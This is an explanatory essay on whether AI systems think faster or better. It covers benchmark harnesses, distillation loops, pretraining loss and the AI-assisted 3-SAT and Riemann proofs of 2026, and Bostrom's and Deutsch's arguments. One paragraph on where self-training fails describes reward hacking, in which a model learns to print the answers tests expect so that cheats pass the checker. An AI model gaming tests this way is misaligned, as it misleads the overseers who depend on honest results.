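| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Mathematics scores rose similarly. In 2025, o4-mini scored about 27% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

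The ARC-AGI-3 list mixes results from different setups, which greatly affect scores. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, gives it tools and controls what it remembers. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes, and the rest of its reasoning is lost after each move. OpenAI argued in July that this loss had held GPT-5.6 Sol's score down to 7.8%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes an alternative that keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses old material when the conversation gets long.

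ARC Prize defended its approach, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, because a common setup without any company's special features makes comparisons between models fair. It has since adopted both, and it calls the second one a provider adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at every effort setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
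|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.7% with reasoning switched off. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than the same weights scored at maximum effort without the adapter. With the standard harness alone, the score from medium effort upwards rises by 16 points, then 4.5, then 3.4, which might suggest ordinary diminishing returns and a ceiling of around 65%.

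Even at "none", the model still wrote its moves over many turns and could learn from how each game responded. The adapter also let it keep more of that history. The limit on the standard harness therefore seems to have come largely from lost memory, and extra thinking on each move could make up for only part of it. A faster chip would not have helped much, because the model would still have had to reconstruct at every move what it had forgotten.

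On the standard harness, the full test cost about $50,000 with reasoning off and $26,000 at maximum effort, probably because a model that figures out a game sooner needs fewer turns to finish it. At maximum effort with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

The trained model still matters. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% in November, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes for the newest model. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%. The standard harness tests how well a model chooses what to write down when it can remember little else. The adapter makes the test closer to what human players do, since they remember earlier moves.

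Tools can also raise a ceiling. In June, Tufa Labs won an ARC-AGI-3 prize with what ARC Prize describes as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. A program can track the state of a game exactly and search through possible moves, so the model doesn't have to do either in its chain of thought. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard harness, although the competition used its own private games and rules.

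A reported ceiling therefore applies to a model together with its memory, tools and checks. It shows a limit of the weights only if improving the memory, tools or checks doesn't raise it. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% was not a limit of its weights, but Gemma 3 270M may have reached one, at least in competition maths.

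## Can the results of long thinking be trained into the model?

Developers can also raise a ceiling by changing the model's weights, and they can use the model's own long thinking as training material. The model works on many problems for much longer than it normally would, and a checker picks out the successful solutions. In a step called distillation, the developer trains the model on those solutions until it reaches similar answers with less effort. The improved model then starts the next round.

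If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of fifty, a hundred attempts will find a solution 87% of the time. But those attempts don't improve the model, so the next person to ask once still has a 2% chance. If training on the successful attempts raises that chance to 20%, ten attempts will find a solution 89% of the time.

The small route-finding models that trained on their own successes, and went from 21% to 92% in four rounds, used a loop of this kind. Reasoning models also do this during reinforcement learning, although both tend to end up writing longer chains instead of shorter ones.

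*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies such gains by whether and how the system keeps them. Extra computation on a question usually produces no lasting change in the model. Some systems update part of themselves during use, such as a memory or a small set of added weights, and keep the gain for later questions. If the gain arrives only through a separate round of training, the survey calls it amortization, a term for spreading a one-off cost over later uses.

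### AlphaGo Zero

The best demonstration of the loop is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Ord describes its training step by step in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

The program began by playing at random. Its neural network took in a board position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Choosing a move directly from this output takes one pass through the network, much like a player's first instinct. A search procedure called the network thousands of times to explore moves and replies, which let it choose better moves than the network did alone.

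In each round, two copies of the network, both using search, played 25,000 games against each other. DeepMind then trained the network so that the moves it favoured without search were closer to those search had favoured, and its estimates of winning were closer to how the games had ended. Without search, the new network was better than the old one, but not as good as the old one with search. Search guided by the new network was stronger than search guided by the old one, so the next round had better moves to train on.

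After 36 hours, the program had passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. At 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. The full run took 40 days and 29 million games, enough for about 1,160 rounds. A professional who played one game a day would need some 79,000 years to play that many games.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
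| Best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Elo ratings predict results from the difference D between two players:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The network alone is rated 2,130 points below the network with search, so it should win about one game in 210,000. Nobody has played enough games to test that figure, but the gap is clearly very large.

The network's rating of 3,055 without search reflects the part of the gain that training made permanent. The network began with random moves and came to play roughly as well as a human professional, but most of the program's superhuman strength still depended on search during the game. Progress levelled off when the network could no longer get much better at predicting the moves that search would choose.

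### Copying the reasoning of a larger model

Developers began distilling language models widely in 2025, mostly to pass reasoning from large models to small ones. That January, DeepSeek released R1 along with six smaller models, made by training existing open models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. The one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. Another model of the same size and family, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to find its own solutions instead of copying R1's, scored 47.0%.

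This training can require very few examples. s1-32B, one of the two models in the AIME experiment on overthinking, was trained on only 1,000 worked examples from a Google reasoning model. That is too few to teach much mathematics, so the training probably helped the model use what it had already learned.

These small models learned a larger model's way of working through a problem, but they still need long chains of thought to apply it. Evidence that later models need fewer tokens is less direct. GPT-5.2 at its low setting matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with about an eighth of the tokens. The loop should produce this kind of reduction, but the two models also differed in many other ways. Epoch AI's warning about brittleness applies too, since a small model can imitate benchmark-style solutions without the underlying ability.

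### Paying once or paying every time

Ord distinguishes two uses of inference compute. A developer can use it in deployment, to answer customers' questions, or in training, to produce long thinking that a better model learns from. The same tokens could serve either purpose, but in deployment the next question requires more compute.

Suppose a developer has a model attempt a million problems a hundred times each, using 10,000 tokens per attempt, or a trillion tokens in total. Ord puts the training text of a GPT-4-level model at around 10 trillion tokens, and a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in answering, so the whole exercise uses about a thirtieth of the compute of the original training. If the resulting model needs 2,000 tokens for an answer that used to take 10,000, it saves a trillion tokens over 125 million answers. A service that answers 300 million questions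 a day would save that many in ten hours.

Long thinking matters more for the comparison between speed and quality when it is used in training. The fast copy that could write 600,000 tokens in ten minutes had the same weights as the slow copy, and its advantage disappeared once the slow copy had enough time. If the developer trains the results of the fast copy's work into the weights, a slow copy of the new model has the advantage too. With perfect distillation, it would answer 77 of the 100 questions in 60,000 tokens, while the old model answered 60. Speed would then have produced a better model in the ordinary sense. Faster chips also shorten every round of this process, which could speed up takeoff.

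Ord does not assume that the loop will work as well for language models as for Go. Its gains might level off early, or each round might need a larger network to absorb the results of the previous one. The rounds might also take too long, or need years of engineering.

### Where the loop fails

Go suits the loop because the rules are exact and every game has a winner. Mathematics and programming are almost as suitable, since a machine can check a proof or run a program. For essays, Ord suggests having a model write many, edit them over several rounds and keep those that score best for originality and insight. Another model would presumably do the scoring, and any error it missed would go into the training data.

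Agreement among attempts can stand in for a checker, as Niu and colleagues note, but training on it can also reinforce a mistake. When a model's most common answer is wrong, a large vote picks that answer. Training the model on it would make the answer more common, so it would win the next vote by a larger margin.

A checker that the model can fool causes a similar problem. Suppose 5% of a model's programs solve the task and another 5% pass only because they print the answers the tests expect. Both kinds pass, so half of the training examples are cheats. Printing expected answers is simple and works on many tasks, so the model may well learn it faster than programming. If so, the share of cheats grows with each round while the pass rate keeps rising. The model that learned to skip its reasoning to avoid a length penalty failed in much the same way.

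Shortening the reasoning can also remove tokens the model needs. Some tokens in a long chain are repetition or checks that a better model could skip, but others carry a partial result to the next step. Mirtaheri and colleagues' shortest-route models failed on the five-stretch puzzle because their short chains left out the search that finds the route.

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how much reasoning it can do without a written chain. Distillation can store answers to common problems, but a model still needs written steps for a long enough stack of cups and cards. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero played better with search than its network did alone, even though the network was trained on the results of search.

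### The fall in pretraining loss

If long thinking makes better models, we should be able to measure the improvement in the models themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI published one such measurement, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and we look up the probability p that it gave to "chocolate". Doing this for every token in a sample and averaging gives:

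loss = −average of ln(p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. This loss is usually called log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from this prediction training, and he wants developers to compare models by their loss. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, which are measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore used to rise by about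 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

The measurement largely misses the effect of the loop in its usual form, reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on that stage at all. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. He credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Since o3 also writes far more before it answers, the 22-point gap reflects both the training and the extra tokens.

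OpenAI's loss hardly changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, so nearly all of the company's progress between them came after pretraining. He cautions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that period, and that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement.

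Other figures also suggest large gains outside pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024 and loosely links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, although o1 did not reach the public until that September. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that capability among open reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still rose 52% as fast as that of the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for closed models. If it does, a limit on loss, which Pachocki proposes as one way for companies to pace development, would at most halve the speed of progress.

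The sudden fall in 2026 is different because the loop can reach pretraining only indirectly. Ord describes one route, in which a reasoning model writes and checks many proofs and programs for the next model to train on. A reasoning model could also filter out the worst human writing. Better text can make a big difference, at least on a small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 12, and newer methods by a factor of about 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a thirty-thousandth of the number used to train GPT-3.

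Neither OpenAI's curve nor METR's fitted slopes can show whether the loop contributed to the fall, because they track loss against release date and not the text each model trained on. gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated human research while catching up on the size of its training runs. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out. Pachocki does expect AI to help find better pretraining methods, perhaps as early as 2027, according to Lorica. That would be another way for long thinking to improve the next model, through its training method instead of its training examples.

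The capability indexes show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a research note in which METR offers a possible explanation. Models differ in how well they use extra tokens as well as in how well they predict text, and the capability tests let them use tokens freely. A model could therefore improve on the tests while its loss stays flat, as OpenAI's models did for years.

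## Do the AI proofs of 2026 show faster thinking or better thinking?

Mathematics is a good test of whether an AI system thinks faster or better than people, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Some famous problems had also been open for so long that lack of time does not easily explain why people failed to solve them. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped to solve several of these problems. If those systems were only faster or more numerous than mathematicians, we would expect them to excel at work that people already knew how to do. A better mind would also find results that people would miss even with far more time.

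### Proofs that people already had

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s after years of mostly solitary work. The new version is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher.

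In October, the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and its human proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents directed by the company's staff finished the work in 24 days.

That is about 625 pages a day. At an invented and probably generous rate of one page converted per person per day, 600 people would need 25 days. The work is also easy to divide. Once someone states an intermediate result precisely, one agent can prove it while another uses it, and Lean checks each piece separately. Bostrom expected collectives to do best on work of this kind, so speed and the number of agents can explain most of both achievements.

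Faster thinking may not fully explain Axiom Math's results, because its agents also exposed errors in the published arguments, and fixing a proof takes more than copying it. But most of the errors were minor, and people had supplied the main ideas.

### An algorithm for 3-SAT

In a 3-SAT problem, the task is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition specifies values for three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, or about a quadrillion for 50 variables.

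In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that, for some fixed c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. A better algorithm might lower c, but not to zero. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that researchers cared about the hypothesis because it implied that many other problems are hard too.

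OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. Leaving out constants and less important factors, its algorithm takes this many steps:

2^(n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

The fraction log log n ÷ √(log n) serves as c, and it shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as n grows. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for 65,536 variables and 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number with 78 digits.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could hold a larger input, so the algorithm has no practical use. OpenAI's model must have found it through mathematical argument, because running and timing programs would show no gain on any input a computer can hold.

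Anthropic separately reached a similar result. Its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

At 100 tokens a second, one copy of a model would write 14 million tokens in about 39 hours. A person would need about 16 months at the pace guessed in the 2024 forum discussion. The hypothesis had stood for 27 years, and specialists must together have spent far longer than 16 months thinking about it. If the model were just a fast specialist, it would be surprising for it to succeed after the equivalent of only 16 months of thinking.

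The comparison has weaknesses. Many researchers assumed the hypothesis in their work, so perhaps few tried hard to refute it. The model also began with everything those researchers had published. Anthropic's paper cites work from 2024 and 2026, so people may have had some of the ingredients only briefly.

The same reference list covers subjects as far apart as satisfiability algorithms and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. A model trained on most of published mathematics can connect two subjects even when few people know both. This breadth differs from both speed and the number of copies, since a thousand fast copies of one specialist would still know only that specialist's field.

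Luck is an unlikely explanation, because two companies' models found the algorithm in the same month. If each serious attempt had a one-in-a-million chance, two successes so close together would be very unlikely unless both companies made an enormous number of attempts. More likely, models of that generation had a reasonable chance of finding it.

### Following a proof and finding one

By 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, accepting weaker bounds for clarity. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. Within a month, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026), a blog post by a writer with a physics doctorate, outlined the argument for general readers.

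So people can follow the result, but that doesn't mean they would have found it. In 3-SAT itself, anyone can check a proposed setting of the variables by reading through the list once, but finding a setting that works can take an enormous search. Similarly, a mathematician may grasp an idea within minutes of reading it, even if their chance of thinking of it was tiny.

The simpler proofs count against a very large gap in quality. Specialists understood the 3-SAT algorithm well enough to simplify it within days, whereas nobody can explain algebra to Vinge's dog. Nothing about the result suggests a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans, which Bostrom's definition requires.

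The result could still meet the looser definition, but only if people would not have found it in practice. They probably would have, given enough time, because the core of the argument builds on existing mathematics and is short enough for individual researchers to rewrite in days. But finding it might have taken two years or fifty, and we can infer little about which from how quickly researchers rewrote the argument.

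### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for anyone who thinks AI systems are only fast. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all zeros of the zeta function, except the easily located ones, lie on a single line. This would limit how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a smooth estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

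Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, likely more Lean than people had ever written. Rubinstein (2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files and running the theorems through a second, independently written checker in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He found no errors.

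Alpöge had a large part in it. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a related theorem about finite number systems. The method limits how many solutions an equation can have by building a polynomial that equals zero many times over at each solution. If a polynomial of degree D has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, then N × m cannot exceed D, so N is at most D ÷ m, and a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit.

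Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Alpöge and Claude looked for one in chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge on the step he thought would astonish his colleagues, which was Claude's suggestion that the chain should have √X links for a sum over primes up to X. The benefit of a chain grows in proportion to its length, while the difficulty of controlling errors grows with the square of the length, and about √X links balances the two.

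Alpöge counts tens of moments like this one. They involved choosing a promising direction, which is closer to what people mean by better thinking than checking many cases quickly. But Alpöge had brought Claude to the point where the suggestion made sense. He wrote that he guided the work to the right situation and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) concludes that current AI could not have found the proof on its own. An earlier attempt gives this some support. In August, Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had prompted an unreleased research version of Claude to work on the hypothesis. The model came up with 650 ideas, none of which worked. On a second try, it coordinated about 60 subagents, helper copies that each took on part of the work, for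 a day and a half. They ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of Python programs.

The attempt did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a known bound on a related problem, which Howlett called significant progress in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. It used 31 million output tokens, more than twice as many as the 3-SAT algorithm took, so token count alone does not determine what a model can solve.

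### Could people have proved it?

The best evidence that people could have proved the Riemann hypothesis with more time is a manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had been working on a proof without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The manuscript is over 900 pages long, and Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he or someone else completes it, that will show that a person could solve the problem with more time. If the gaps can't be fixed, we will know little more than before, since one failed attempt does not show that every later one would fail.

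Alpöge's proof draws on an unusual amount of mathematics. Reacting to an AI-led breakdown of it, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that it contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge admits he has little mastery of one of its main subjects, the theory of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups. Number theorists collectively have this knowledge, but probably no one person has all of it, and a group has to pass ideas between members who only partly understand one another.

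A person who lived for several centuries could presumably learn all of these subjects. So a human mind with enough time might have found the proof, and people's short careers may have been the obstacle. On that view, breadth gives the model what a very long life would give a mathematician. But breadth isn't the same as running quickly, because the model had learned the material before anyone asked it about the problem.

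People do not yet understand the proof as well as they understand the 3-SAT algorithm. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but his draft of 22 November still rested on thirteen hypotheses that he had not proved outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

A confusing first proof often becomes clearer with time. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to almost prove that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six. On 25 November, five days after the release of Alpöge's proof, Anthropic researchers posted a version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have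 also made sense of an AI proof of a weaker statement. So people may still come to understand a proof that is unreadable in its first month.

### Model, compute and guidance changed together

Comparing the August attempt with the November proof might seem to show what made the difference, but too much changed in between.

| | August attempt | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Human guide | Sumner, not a mathematician | Alpöge, a number theorist |
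| Time | Two sessions, the second lasting a day and a half | About six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November |
| Output tokens | 31 million | Undisclosed |

Claude had probably improved too. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so he could also build on newer mathematics. The proof most likely came from some mixture of better weights, longer thinking, expert guidance and the new result.

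The missing token count matters most for the question of speed. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) criticizes Alpöge for not discussing the computing power behind the proof, even though he works for a company with enormous resources. If the work took 100 million tokens, the model's judgement was probably good, but if it took 100 billion, extensive searching may have made up for weaker judgement.

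Anthropic could separate these factors by giving the August model the same guide and the same number of tokens as the later model. Testing a newer model would be less informative, because its training data may have included the published proof, or it could look the proof up.

Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, but a list of successes doesn't show how many problems the models failed to solve. A company that tries thousands of open problems will solve those that happen to suit its models, such as problems that need ideas from several distant fields.

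The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, points out in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that people had named it as a warning sign of dangerous AI before a model proved it. The proof also came much sooner than most people expected. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

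Even so, the result comes from a field where Lean can reject a wrong step. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

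## Are speed and quality still two different things?

The idea that a person with several centuries could have proved the Riemann hypothesis is one case of a more general claim, that any mind can do whatever another mind can do, given enough time. If that claim is true, a quality superintelligence is just a very fast one. People were arguing about this long before language models.

### Twenty poodles and a program

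In *Genius dogs* (1997), a message to a mailing list, Bostrom asked whether a human brain would be a superintelligence if sped up enough, and whether a dog's brain would be. Vinge had implied four years earlier that the dog's would not. Bostrom thought that even dogs could perform at the level of a genius, and he described a method for getting them to do so.

The recipe relies on the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads one symbol at a time from a long tape, looks up a rule in a fixed table, writes a symbol and moves along the tape. With the right rules and enough tape, it can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Bostrom pointed out that an ordinary person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can carry out a Turing machine's steps by hand. If a superintelligence's thinking is computation, then a fast enough person following the right program could produce the same output.

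Dogs can follow rules too. In the recipe, trainers teach twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pressing a paw, which Bostrom expected to take a few months. Engineers then copy the dogs' brains into a very large computer and show them a virtual tape. The tape also contains the instructions, so the dogs have nothing to remember. The program is either a general algorithm for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius's brain. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the dogs vote on every step, and any dog that disagrees with the majority gets a virtual electric shock.

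Voting makes the pack much more reliable than a single dog if the dogs err independently. Suppose each dog makes a mistake on 1% of steps, which would soon ruin a long calculation by one dog. The chance that ten or more dogs are wrong at the same step is then about 2 in 10¹⁵, so the pack could expect to work for hundreds of trillions of steps before the vote failed. Copies of a language model gain less from voting because they tend to make the same mistakes.

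Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) replied that Bostrom should have attributed intelligence to the program, not to whoever carries it out. It makes no difference whether a human, a dog or a robot follows the steps, he wrote, because "it's the program that's intelligent or not". He thought the philosopher John Searle had made a similar mistake. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, and concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In Yudkowsky's view, Searle should have looked for intelligence in the rules, not in the person. Yudkowsky also thought that the answer to Bostrom's first question depends on how intelligence is defined. A sped-up brain is more intelligent if intelligence means raw computing speed, but not if it means what he called "smartness".

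Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree about what the dogs would produce but disagree about what explains it. The recipe lists a "universal intelligence algorithm" alongside the poodles, and speed doesn't supply that algorithm. It only determines how soon the results arrive. Suppose that simulating one second of a genius's thought takes 10¹⁵ steps and that the pack completes one step a second. The simulation would take about 32 million years, or 32 years at Vinge's millionfold speedup.

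In a reasoning model, the chip corresponds to the dogs, because it does the arithmetic regardless of what the arithmetic is for. The weights are most of the program, and the chain of thought is the tape. A faster chip, like faster dogs, therefore runs the same program in less time.

The comparison is loose because a language model can also follow instructions that it reads, so some of the program can be on the tape, either because a user put it in the prompt or because the model wrote it earlier in its reasoning. A model that followed instructions perfectly and never ran out of memory could run any program, but it would still have to get the program from somewhere. Trying every possible program would take far too long. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs that are 1,000 bits long, the length of about 125 characters of text, and a millionfold speedup would let the search cover programs only 20 bits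 longer in the same time. Training lets a model search for a good method more efficiently than by trying every possibility.

### Deutsch's universal minds

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *David Deutsch* that an artificial general intelligence would be capable of the same kinds of thinking as a human, and no others. In his view, brains can run any program, so their hardware limits them only in speed and memory. He thinks people can add to both, because if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

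Deutsch was answering people such as the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that some truths may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replied that any special hardware needed to grasp such truths must be a kind of computer. If someone were born without the part of the brain that does mathematical insight, a device that computed the signals that part would have sent could replace it. This also answers Bostrom's argument from people who cannot hear a tune, since Deutsch would say that we could add any circuitry we lack.

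Patel objected that people already differ greatly in what they can understand. He cited a literacy survey in which between 21% and 24% of American adults fell in the lowest band and could not reliably do things like total a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that in principle they could, because he attributed nearly all such differences to software, meaning what people have learned and want to learn. He even thought that engineers could program an ape with a human intellect, though they would have to make intricate changes to its neurons, as in Vinge's example of the cleverly rewired dog.

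Deutsch's claim is about what a mind could become after suitable additions, so it is close to Bostrom's claim that all forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach. Bostrom could accept most of it and still say that minds differ in what they can do now. Deutsch himself grants that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve.

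Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, questioned the step from ordinary brains to universal ones. One argued that a universal Turing machine has infinite memory and accepts any program, while humans have finite memories and cannot wipe and reload their brains, which limits the theories they can entertain. Another distinguished computing from understanding, since a person with endless paper and time could work out the value of a function by rote and have no idea what the answer meant. He expected that a gradually augmented version of himself could come to understand anything, but doubted that this future self could explain it to him today, any more than he could explain semiconductor physics to himself at five.

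Deutsch can fairly reply that the augmented person is still a person. But augmentation then includes changes to how someone thinks as well as how quickly, and nobody disputes that such changes can let a mind do more.

### What "enough time" hides

The 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book returned to the poodle argument by asking whether a quality superintelligence is just a radically faster human. The group reasoned that if a person can carry out a Turing machine's steps, however slowly, then a person can solve any problem that a computer can.

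In principle, inference-time reasoning dissolves the distinction between speed and quality for anything that amounts to computation. But this holds only without a time limit, and the definition of quality superintelligence refers to tasks that humans cannot do *in practice*. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A machine that had checked 10¹⁸ possibilities every second since the beginning would have covered about 2¹¹⁸ of them, enough to try every combination of 118 independent yes-or-no choices. A machine a million times faster would have covered every combination of 138.

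A better method can help far more than extra speed. For a 3-SAT problem with 200 variables, trying every combination of values at 10¹⁸ a second would take about 5 × 10³⁴ years. An algorithm that needed 1.31ⁿ steps for n variables would finish in a little over three days at the same speed. Brute force would need a computer about 6 × 10³⁶ times faster to match it. So a slow mind that knows the algorithm can solve problems that a mind without it could not solve in the lifetime of the universe, even though both only do arithmetic.

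A fast mind could use its extra time to look for the algorithm. Whether it finds one depends on how likely it is to have the right ideas, and small differences in that likelihood at each step multiply over a long argument, as they do with the 20-token proof idea. This is still a difference of degree, but for any realistic purpose it works like a difference of kind.

Until October 2026, someone making this point might also have said that no method could ever solve problems like 3-SAT in less than exponential time. That claim rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic then refuted. The new algorithm has no practical use, so these problems are as hard in practice as before, but the theoretical reason for expecting them to stay hard is gone.

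Whether P equals NP is still an open question. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. If the two were equal, and the algorithm that proved it were fast enough to use, a short program could find any computer-checkable proof of reasonable length. Good ideas would then matter much less in mathematics, and speed would make up for much of a lack of quality. Most researchers expect the classes to differ. In that case, no program can quickly solve every problem in NP, and a mind whose guesses suit a particular subject keeps its advantage there.

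Some problems provably take exponential time, such as perfect play in chess on boards of any size. They help little in telling speed from quality, because the barrier applies to every mind. The relevant problems have a short solution that one mind would find quickly and another would not.

Members of the reading group also noticed that a system that gets 10% faster finishes every task slightly sooner, while a system that gets better can suddenly do some previously hopeless tasks quickly, as when a new approximation method reaches a level of accuracy that the old one never could. Another participant pointed out that speed and quality can be mistaken for each other. A method that sorts a million items in n log n steps instead of n² is about 50,000 times faster, and to someone searching for a new design, that speed might look like better judgement. Running an experiment more times reduces its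 error rate, which looks like quality but takes only time.

### Speed tests and power tests

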